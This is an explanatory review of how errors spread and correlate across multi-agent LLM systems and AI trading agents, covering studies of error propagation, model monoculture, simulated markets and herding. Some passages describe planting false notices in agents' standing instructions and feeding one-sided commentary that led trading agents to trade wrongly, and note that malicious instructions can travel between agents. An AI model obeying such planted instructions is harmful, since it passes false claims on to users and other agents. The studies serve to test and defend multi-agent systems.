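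A codeword is neither true nor false, though, so the agents had no reason to drop it. The experiment measures copying and gives little evidence about whether agents can correct a mistake. When the team fitted the model to logs of agents handling false claims, the recovery rates were still only 0 to 0.02 in one set of fits, and 0.08 and 0.10 in another. With so little recovery, almost any network with two-way links is over the threshold, so the threshold is a poor tool for telling safe designs from dangerous ones. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

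They also tested teams of three or four agents, built with six popular software frameworks, by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up adopting the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. The notice spread even in teams that included a reviewer.

These figures are alarming, but an error's chance of spreading depends heavily on where it enters. The researchers put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow. When they instead inserted a plain false claim through the ordinary application inputs, it almost never affected the team's final result. The exception was one framework, MetaGPT, on maths and logic problems, where the claim affected 47% of results.

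Where an error starts also matters. In two frameworks with a star layout, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. A star has a lower ρ than a fully linked team of the same size, but the coordinator's mistakes still reach everyone, so a developer who can check only one agent's output should choose the coordinator's. Malicious instructions can spread along the same links.

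As a remedy, Xie and colleagues propose a software layer between the agents that splits every message into individual claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on supported claims and returns contradicted ones to the sender for rewriting. The operator chooses whether the layer looks up uncertain claims or forwards them with a warning. In tests with planted false claims, the layer kept the final result free of them in 89% to 94% of runs on average, depending on how much it looked up. The rate fell to 58% in the worst combination of framework and setting.

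When each agent reviewed its own message before sending it, only 32% of results stayed clean. The layer's most thorough setting used about four and a half times as much text per successful task as self-review. It also looked claims up in a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the tests, and a company whose agents work on new problems may not have a comparable source.

### What "17.2 times" measures

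*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most quoted figures on how errors grow in agent teams. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks: web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget, so the differences should come from how the agents were organised.

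The 2026 revision defines the figures of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator as "trace-level" factors, which estimate from records of the agents' work how much extra computation arose from failures of coordination. People often repeat these figures as the number of times errors are amplified, but the teams can't have given 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed on 53% of tasks. Kim and colleagues put the separate "task-level" factor, which is a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply slightly lower values, which appear in the last column below.

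| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Trace-level factor | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Not applicable | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | Not at all; a program joins up their answers | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | Everyone debates with everyone | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | Through a coordinator, with some direct contact | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
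| Centralised | Through a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The highest trace-level factor, 17.2, belongs to the one team whose agents never exchange messages, so it can't measure errors passing from agent to agent. Kim and colleagues also found that the factor didn't significantly predict success on its own once they accounted for other measures of coordination (p = 0.658). The paper's introduction nevertheless describes individual mistakes that "cascade to the final output", which helps explain why so many readers mistake the number for a count of wrong answers.

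At the task level, independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent. Teams whose agents communicated did about as well as a single agent but took many more turns. A team with a coordinator, for example, took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent.

### When another agent corrects errors

The results behind those averages varied greatly by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. One agent could read the company's official filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator could then compare their findings. On Minecraft planning, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. The single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object,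 while the team used its budget on messages about who should do what.

Coordinators were especially good at restoring missing context. Single agents forgot or ignored something already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with a coordinator. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules, introduced a new kind of error in which agents misunderstood each other or got out of sync. This happened in 12% of cases.

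The best-supported finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent is good enough, which in these tests meant a success rate of about 45%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to coordination overhead, which was easier to see because they held the total computing budget fixed. A company that pays for more computing might benefit from extra agents beyond that point. The tests used the leading models of 2025, and today's would exceed 45% on many of the same tasks.

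Suppose a first agent is wrong with probability q, and a second agent repairs a share c of its errors but spoils a share f of its correct answers. The second agent helps only if c × q is greater than f × (1 − q). If the first agent is wrong half the time and the second repairs 80% of its errors, the second can spoil almost 80% of the correct answers and still do more good than harm. If the first agent is wrong only 1% of the time, the second, with the same repair rate, must spoil less than about 0.8% of them. As models improve, the second agent therefore needs to be much more careful about what it changes. This may partly explain why, as Nilayam and colleagues note, the gains researchers once reported from having agents debate have not reappeared with the latest models.

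To catch an error, a second agent also needs evidence that the first agent's message doesn't contain. An agent that checks the tablet order against the discharge letter will always approve 25 milligrams of warfarin, but might notice the missing decimal point if it opens the doctor's original note. This kind of evidence is easy to get for software, because an agent can run a program and see whether it works.

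Finally, the reviewer must be able to stop a message. Xie and colleagues tested a version of their protective layer that examined every message but couldn't block or return claims. It kept 3% of final results clean, compared with 2% when there was no layer.

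## How shared models and data make many applications fail together

Applications can fail together without exchanging a message. Suppose a thousand hospitals each use a note-summarising application that breaks down on one day in a hundred. If the breakdowns are unrelated, about ten hospitals have one on any day, and each can borrow a pharmacist from a neighbour to check doses by hand. Now suppose all the applications use the same model, and faulty updates to that model cause every breakdown. On ninety-nine days in a hundred nothing breaks down, and on the other all thousand hospitals need extra pharmacists at once. Both cases average ten breakdowns a day, so someone looking only at each application's reliability couldn't tell them apart.

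This is a correlated failure, in which many applications fail at the same time or in the same way because they have something in common. The right precaution depends on what they share. In the table below, a thousand shops' purchasing agents all get their fan orders wrong.

| What the shops share | What goes wrong | Would a second supplier of models help? |
|---|---|---|
| One model, or the company that supplies it | An update makes the model read "40" as "400" | Yes |
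| Similar habits in different models | The models all learned mostly from American text and read a British supplier's 5/7 as 7 May, so the fans arrive two months early | Only if the second model reads dates differently |
| An information source | A weather service forecasts a heatwave that never comes | No |

When many applications depend on the same model, or on very similar ones, they form a monoculture. The word comes from farming, where a field of one crop variety does well until a disease arrives that the variety can't resist.

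### How concentrated the suppliers are

Most consumers use the same chatbot supplier. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites StatCounter data for September 2026 in which one company accounted for 80.5% of the world's chatbot use and the next largest for 10.9%. Economists summarise such shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, H, which is the sum of the squared shares. H is 1 for a single supplier and 0.1 for ten equal ones. For chatbots it is 0.66, equivalent to about one and a half equal suppliers. The true concentration is probably higher, because several chatbots run on the same models.

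Businesses that build applications spread their money more widely. The top three suppliers received 40%, 27% and 21% of spending on direct software access to models, according to figures for December 2025 from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Kohli also cites. These shares give an H of about 0.28, which is between the values for three and four equal suppliers.

Two surveys show a handful of suppliers doing most of the business in models for companies, but disagree about which one leads. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, which surveyed 100 executives, gives OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Menlo put Anthropic first in mid-2025, with 32% of companies' use of models. Each firm has invested in the company its survey favours, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out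 for a16z and AI CERTS's *Evolving LLM Market* notes for Menlo.

In a16z's survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in live products and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. Using both protects a company only if its applications can switch between them. A company that uses one supplier for customer service and the other for coding has no backup for either, and an outage at either supplier will stop some of its work.

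### How often different models make the same mistake

A second supplier is less useful if its model makes the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong, so agreement on correct answers was excluded.

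In one set, with 71 models and four options per question, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, as did models with the same basic design. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

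Random picking is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time when both were wrong. The answer key may also contain errors, in which case two models that both give the right answer will be counted as making the same mistake. This will happen most often with the best models.

Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. A customer who used one model to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

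Similar mistakes also weaken voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models answer legal questions and took the majority answer, which was right 84.3% of the time. The best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right. (Some of the shortfall must come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.)

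A model that grades other models will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

They also simulated hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. All the firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM to rank them, about 20% received none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, and it isn't a problem if every firm rejects them. The paper also cites a theoretical argument that monoculture helps applicants on average, because about as many people get hired and those with several offers can choose among them. But if one model misjudges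 a good applicant's CV, the others are likely to misjudge it too, so applying to more firms won't help much.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how similar language models' forecasting errors are. Three older models, GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated the chance of "yes" on 568 questions about real events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

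That comparison may mislead. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so any two forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. If half the answers are yes and two people guess independently at random around 50%, typically landing about 20 points above or below that, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro found no sign that human forecasters had picked up the models' biases, but the test could easily have missed a small effect.

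### Why adding agents does not remove a shared error

Many systems depend on the average of many decisions, as a market price does. Averaging cancels out errors in different directions but keeps errors in the same direction.

Suppose N agents each estimate what an asset is worth. The variance of each agent's error, σ², is the average squared distance of the error from its mean. The average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. (This has nothing to do with ρ(A) in the model of spreading errors, which measured how strongly agents were linked.)

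The variance of the sum of all the errors has two ingredients. One is the N individual variances, which add up to Nσ². The other is the covariance of each agent with every other agent. There are N(N − 1) of these, and they average ρσ². The total is Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ². Dividing the sum of the errors by N gives their average, and divides the variance by N²:

Variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

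The first term shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows, but the second doesn't depend on N, so adding agents can't bring the total below the second term.

With σ² = 1, the average error of a hundred independent agents has a variance of 0.01. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505, about fifty times as much, so the hundred agents average out their errors about as well as two independent agents. Even a million agents would only reduce the variance to just over 0.5. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), this lower limit rises if the agents also defer to one another.

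The 60% agreement on wrong answers can't go into this formula, because ρ is a correlation between errors, not a share of matching answers. Because ρ is an average, it also doesn't show which agents fail together. A group of fifty copies of one model and fifty of an unrelated one has almost the same ρ, and so almost the same variance, as a hundred agents in which every pair has a correlation of 0.5. But a bad update to one model would affect exactly half of the first group.

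### What Ross and colleagues found in a simulated market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for this floor in real models. They divided each trade into a corrective part and a remainder. If an asset worth $120 sells for $100, the corrective part is the buying that the $20 gap explains. The remainder is everything else, including reactions to recent trends and analysts' opinions. These reactions may be sensible, but they won't cancel out if every agent shares them.

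The team gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model for each scenario, removed the corrective part and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders matched more closely in more capable pairs, whether the team measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model and had a floor of 0.010 for a large group, which implies a ρ of about 0.48.

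There are only seven models, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 21 separate observations would be. The result about companies is weaker still, because the paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied hundreds of models and found that the company does matter. Weak models might also simply trade more erratically, which would lower their correlation with every other model even if they shared the same habits.

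The team then built a market for one asset and ran it for 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that buy and sell at random. The price moved with the balance of orders. Each LLM agent saw the price and a rough estimate of the true value. The team tried Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model, with five runs per condition.

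When the agents had accurate information, replacing noise traders with them brought the price closer to the true value. The tracking error, which is the average distance between the two, fell steadily for all three models. With no noise traders left, it was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini had the lowest error because it traded most aggressively on any gap it detected.

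In the last experiment, the team added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt in every round. Mixed commentary did little harm. In the other condition, all eight pieces said that the estimate of true value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. The tracking error then grew with the share of LLM agents, reaching five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. An agent that believed the commentary would value an asset worth 120 at no more than 96, so it would sell at 100 when it should have bought. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% under mixed commentary.

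This experiment is better evidence about shared information than about capable models. Every market contained copies of a single model, so none of the runs tested whether different models fail together. The commentary told the agents how to trade, and they mostly followed it. The noise traders can't read, so the commentary couldn't mislead them. Human traders with the same commentary would have made a fairer comparison. The experiment also had only three runs per condition, and its market had no informed traders who could profit by betting against the misled agents.

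### Two million clients, two opinions

Kohli used the estimate from Ross and colleagues in a larger simulation in which AI advisers manage part of the stock market for many clients. Each client has an agent that follows simple rules and does not use an LLM. The agent assesses 20 large American stocks, adjusts the portfolio, applies automatic risk rules and trades immediately. Half of the agents sell shares when prices become more volatile, and three in ten halve their exposure when a client's portfolio falls more than 15% below its peak. The stocks' underlying movements come from real returns between 1990 and 2022.

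The simulation has its own version of the floor. For a very large number of clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is

1 / [(1 − h) × C], where C = ρₓ + (1 − ρₓ) × H

Here ρₓ is the correlation between different suppliers' models, H is the concentration index, and h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances. Kohli took ρₓ = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues and assumed h = 0.4. With H = 0.66, the formula gives 2.0, so the views of two million clients' agents vary only as much as those of two independent investors. At the business market's concentration, the result is 2.7. Even with an unlimited number of equal suppliers, it is only 3.5, because their models would still resemble one another.

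A second formula covers forced selling. When prices fall, the risk rules trigger sales, which push prices down further and trigger more sales. If every 1% fall causes a further fall of κ%, the original fall is multiplied by 1 + κ + κ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − κ) when κ is below 1. The fall doubles if κ is 0.5 and becomes twenty times as large if κ is 0.95. If κ is 1 or more, the formula puts no limit on the fall.

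Those multipliers assume that selling twice as many shares moves the price twice as far. Kohli's full simulation uses the square-root rule that research on real markets supports, under which selling four times as many shares only doubles the effect on the price. Under this rule, the selling died down by itself. Even when Kohli went back to the proportional rule and gave every agent risk rules, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which makes a fall about 6% larger.

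### Where concentration matters, and which remedies worked

Kohli mainly measures how far the agents push the market down over five days, and reports the fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. When agents managed 5% of the market, this fall was about 1.4%, roughly one and a half to two times as large as with older automated advisers, which work from the same views but review each client once a month. Surprisingly, the fall was no larger when all the agents used a single supplier.

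This is because an agent that favors a company usually buys its shares by selling others. If a million agents agree, they crowd into the same few stocks but keep their money in the market. The risk rules, however, take money out of the market by requiring many agents to swap shares for cash on the same day.

Concentration mattered much more when one supplier's model went wrong. Kohli gave the agents of one supplier a falsely gloomy view for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that supplier served 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When the agents of every supplier received the false view, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3%, whether one supplier dominated or ten had equal shares. Similarly, in the fan example, a second supplier protects a shop from a bad update but not from a bad weather forecast.

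The remedies that worked changed how the agents traded, not what they believed.

| Remedy | Change in the size of the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers | +0.2% (no real effect) |
| Much more personal views for each client | +6% |
| Random noise in each agent's views | Up to +12% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| Limiting the agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Giving clients' risk rules different settings | −52% |
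| Slower trades, trading limit and different settings combined | −63% |

The combined measures had no measurable cost to clients. They also helped in a replay of the 2020 crash. With agents managing 10% of the market, the crash was 8.6 percentage points deeper than the real one, and the combined measures cut the difference to about 2.5 points, with a wide margin of error. In a replay of the slower 2008 decline, the agents made the market's lowest point slightly higher, because they sold early and had begun to buy again before the bottom.

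The best remedy depends on the rule. Giving the agents different settings worked well for rules that respond to volatility, because all the agents see the same volatility on the same day. Slower trading worked better for rules that respond to losses.

The result on supplier diversity depends heavily on how Kohli built the simulation. The risk rules are separate from the models, and every supplier's agents draw on the same set of rules, so changing supplier cannot change when an agent sells. If real LLM agents decide for themselves when to sell, a shared model could still cause market-wide selling. The simulation also leaves out rival traders, who might soften a fall by buying cheap shares or worsen it by selling before the agents do. Kohli notes that data on agents' actual trades, which could settle such questions, do not yet exist at scale.

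### Evidence that LLM traders steady markets

Other experiments suggest that LLMs could make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) compared LLMs with 32 finance professionals from a 2009 experiment. Each trader decides whether to buy an asset worth either 0 or 100, after seeing earlier traders' decisions and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Herding here means ignoring the signal and following the majority.

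Averaged over four models, the LLMs fully followed their own signal in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a version where traders could not be sure there was any news about the asset, the LLMs did so in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. Tables in Hansen and Lee's 2026 update show that the professionals herded in about 5% and 6% of decisions in the two versions, and that the LLMs never did.

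Never herding can be a mistake, because other people's trades contain information. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 considered what it would do with a bad signal, calculated a value of 30 from that signal alone and chose to sell. The expected value was 83 once the earlier trades were included, so it should have bought. When Hansen and Lee gave the models guidance on maximising profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions. A bank would probably give its trading agents similar guidance, so those agents may herd more than the models did without it.

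The models also shared a human tendency to follow signals better when green means good news and red means bad. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the share of decisions that fully followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%.

These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. In both experiments, the agents relied heavily on the information in their prompts. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal, so the errors were largely independent and tended to cancel. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, the errors added up because every agent received the same false commentary. Hansen and Lee state that they did not study monoculture. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes another experiment that fits this explanation, in which models copied analysts' ratings when the ratings appeared in their prompts.

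Studies of price bubbles conflict more directly. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a type of trading game in which people reliably produce bubbles and crashes, and found that LLM traders mostly kept prices near the asset's true value. Their portfolios were also more similar than people's, so stable prices don't prove that the traders are diverse. But *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that LLM traders expected recent price movements to continue and reproduced classic results from human bubble experiments. The two studies used different models and market rules, and neither result necessarily holds for today's agents.

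Copies of one model don't always act alike. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had 30 LLM investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Withdrawals hurt the investors who stayed, as in a bank run. All 30 withdrew when the fund was clearly weak and stayed when it was clearly strong. In between, the best choice depended on what the others would do, and the investors split, even though they had identical prompts and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. Some based their decision on the others staying calm, and some on the worst case.

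For comparison, the team tested simple trial-and-error algorithms, which moved together much more than the LLM investors. Once a fund had some chance of losing everything, the algorithms ran even if it was strong, because a few bad losses had taught them not to stay. The LLM investors were less prone to such runs, but Anand and colleagues warn that disagreement among these investors makes a fund's fate hard to predict. Applications that share an LLM could therefore act less alike than expected, at least when a decision is finely balanced.

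Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, partly because trading firms have not yet handed much work over to agents. Bank of England official Breeden (2026) said in her speech *Agents of change* that these firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents that respond alike to the same events could make prices more volatile in a crisis. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that her colleague Jonathan Hall gave a similar warning in November.

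In *Project Logos*, which began in June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are putting LLM portfolio managers into a simulated market to find out what makes the agents act alike and what happens under stress. Economists already have ways to measure herding in real trading records, but none of the studies covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* had applied them to agents trading in live markets.

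## Feedback and imitation between models

Applications that share a model can fail together without reacting to one another. When they do react, one application's output changes what another does, and the effect can come back to the first as new input. Each pass through this feedback loop can shrink or enlarge a disturbance.

### A $24 million textbook

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for an out-of-print textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54, and the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. Eisen checked the page over the following days and worked out the rules behind the prices of the two new copies.

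Two rival sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used software to set their prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Neither program had an upper limit on price.

A full round multiplies the price by both numbers, and 0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.268. Both prices therefore rose by 27% a day and doubled about every three days. If the two multipliers are a and b, a starting price P becomes P × (ab)ⁿ after n rounds. The price grows without limit if ab is greater than 1, stays constant if ab equals 1, and falls towards zero if ab is less than 1. Because profnath's discount was so small, any markup above about 0.17% by bordeebook would have made both prices keep rising.

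Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered it, so its price had to cover that cost. Testing either program against a rival with a fixed price would have found nothing wrong, because the program would have set one sensible price and stopped.

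Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping, on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, probably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Under the same pricing rules, bordeebook's price would have returned to its peak in about 51 days, but *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (The Register, 2011) reports that profnath had stopped competing a week later. The spiral did little harm, since nobody had to buy the book and a price that changes once a day leaves people plenty of time to intervene.

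### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, a feedback loop ran through American financial markets, where programs reacted within seconds. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), regulators found that a fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for its sales to equal 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

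High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, although it looked like strong demand. The price fell 1.7% in those few seconds.

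An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers used the time to place orders, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause ended the fall even though the fund company's program kept selling for about six more minutes as prices rose.

The exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, but pauses by trading firms made things worse. Many firms' systems stopped trading individual shares when prices dropped sharply, and some firms then withdrew altogether. This removed buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving, and some shares traded for a penny.

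The feedback loop explains how fast prices fell better than why they started falling. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, objected that the fund company made less than 5% of the sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded from trading records that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not cause it.

These programs followed fixed rules and did not use language models. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a crash of similar size and added 400 LLM traders that sell when prices fall, which deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. Halts that didn't wait for a model's answer and fixed loss limits outside the model each removed the extra drop. In Kohli's simulation, by contrast, forced selling died down on its own, so the danger depends heavily on how much each agent sells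 and how far those sales move the price.

### Herding in a simulated music market

Imitation creates a feedback loop when later participants can see earlier choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts. In Music Lab, people chose unfamiliar songs to download, and some could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each one.

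The new experiment used 48 songs that an AI music generator had just produced, so no model could have been trained on them. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics without hearing the music, and decided whether to recommend each one.

The team tested 13 models separately, each in 17 "worlds", or groups of agents that could not see the other groups. In the one independent world, 1,440 agents saw nothing about each other's choices. Each of the other 16 worlds had 720 agents, who took turns and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Half of these worlds listed the songs in random order (weak influence), and half put the most recommended songs at the top (strong influence). This comes to 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

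The independent world matters because copies of one model often agree without any imitation. It gives each song's "intrinsic appeal", meaning its share of recommendations from agents that chose alone. The team then measured how far each influenced world departed from those shares, using a standard quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in the influenced world, qᵢ is its share in the independent world, and Σ is the sum over all songs. D is zero if the shares match. If two songs split the independent recommendations equally, D is 0.02 when influence changes the split to 60–40 and 0.37 when it changes to 90–10.

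The models' divergence averaged about nine times the human benchmark from Music Lab under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The gap narrowed because people's divergence rose more steeply than the models' when popular songs moved to the top of the list.

These multiples are easy to misread because D can grow much faster than the shift in shares. In the two-song example, D grows eighteenfold while the shift grows only fourfold, from 10 percentage points to 40. D also rises sharply when a song with almost no independent support becomes a hit. The models may have had more such songs, because their independent recommendations were much more concentrated than people's.

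### Early luck and self-correction

The same model, given the same songs, produced different hits in different worlds, so the herd did not always form around the best songs. Hashemi and colleagues measured this variation by comparing each song's share across every pair of worlds. Under weak influence, all 13 models were less predictable than people. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people, and the other ten were less predictable.

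The choices of the first 30 agents had a large effect on which songs won. The table gives correlations for some of the populations under strong influence.

| Population | Final shares and intrinsic appeal | First 30 agents' shares and later agents' shares |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

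With Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, and that ranking had little to do with what the model preferred when choosing alone. GPT-5's figures are harder to interpret because its first 30 agents probably liked much the same songs as the other agents, so some of the match with later agents would have occurred without imitation.

A herd that starts badly can recover if enough later agents follow their own judgment. To test for recovery, the team split each world's recommendations in half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the correlation rose in 15 of 16 worlds. The average went from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among LLMs, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The experiment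 ended after 720 agents, so it can't rule out a later recovery.

More capable models, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, herded less. The index combines tests of coding, science, problem-solving and work as an agent. The rank correlation between index score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where −1 would mean that every higher-scoring model diverged less. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged about a third as far as the others under strong influence. The strongest models of late 2026 would presumably herd even less, but the trend is based on 13 models, and even the less susceptible ones did not reliably correct themselves.

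### Why the human comparison is rough

People in Music Lab listened to recordings by real bands and downloaded songs for themselves, while the agents read lyrics and recommended songs to others. People also chose how many songs to sample, and in the weak-influence version they saw a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark, and say that a conclusive comparison would require a new experiment with people doing the same task as the agents.

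People strongly favour whatever is at the top of a list, even a randomly ordered one, and most of the models did not. This difference may hide part of the gap between people and models, because some of what looks like human herding under strong influence may be a reluctance to read 48 titles. It can't explain the result under weak influence, where popularity had no effect on position.

The agents also had fairly good reason to follow the count. A title such as "Plastic Moons" reveals little about a song, and the count summarises the opinions of agents that have read the lyrics. When the team let agents read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. In Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, where LLMs herded less than finance professionals, each model had a private signal of known accuracy. An agent with its own good evidence has less reason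 to copy, so a designer can reduce herding by supplying such evidence or by hiding the count until the agent has decided.

### Do larger models correct each other less?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues reach a nearly opposite conclusion about capability in their May 2026 position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They argue that the arrangement of agents matters more than model size, and that larger models make groups more rigid.

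The researchers invented 5,760 loan applications and had four agents assess each one: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. All four used the same model with different instructions. In the chain arrangement, each agent read the application and all the earlier agents' decisions and reasons, and the last agent made the final decision. The researchers tried the agents in different orders. In the parallel arrangement, the four agents worked separately and a fifth agent, the judge, combined their answers.

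| Measure | Small model (3 billion parameters) | Large model (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in the strictest and most lenient orders | 36% and 95% | 72% and 93% |
| Agreement between agents in the chain | About 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Errors that later agents corrected | About 20% | Under 0.1% |
| Approval of low-credit and high-credit applicants by the judge | 95% and 100% | 75% and 90% |

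Topology clearly matters here, since with the small model an applicant's chances could depend more on which agent went first than on anything in the application. The larger model did better on two of the paper's three problems. Its approval rate varied by about 21 percentage points depending on the order of the agents, compared with 59 for the small model, and its judge still distinguished good credit from bad, while the small model's judge approved almost everyone. These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives narrower ranges. The claim that larger models make things worse is based on agreement and error correction.

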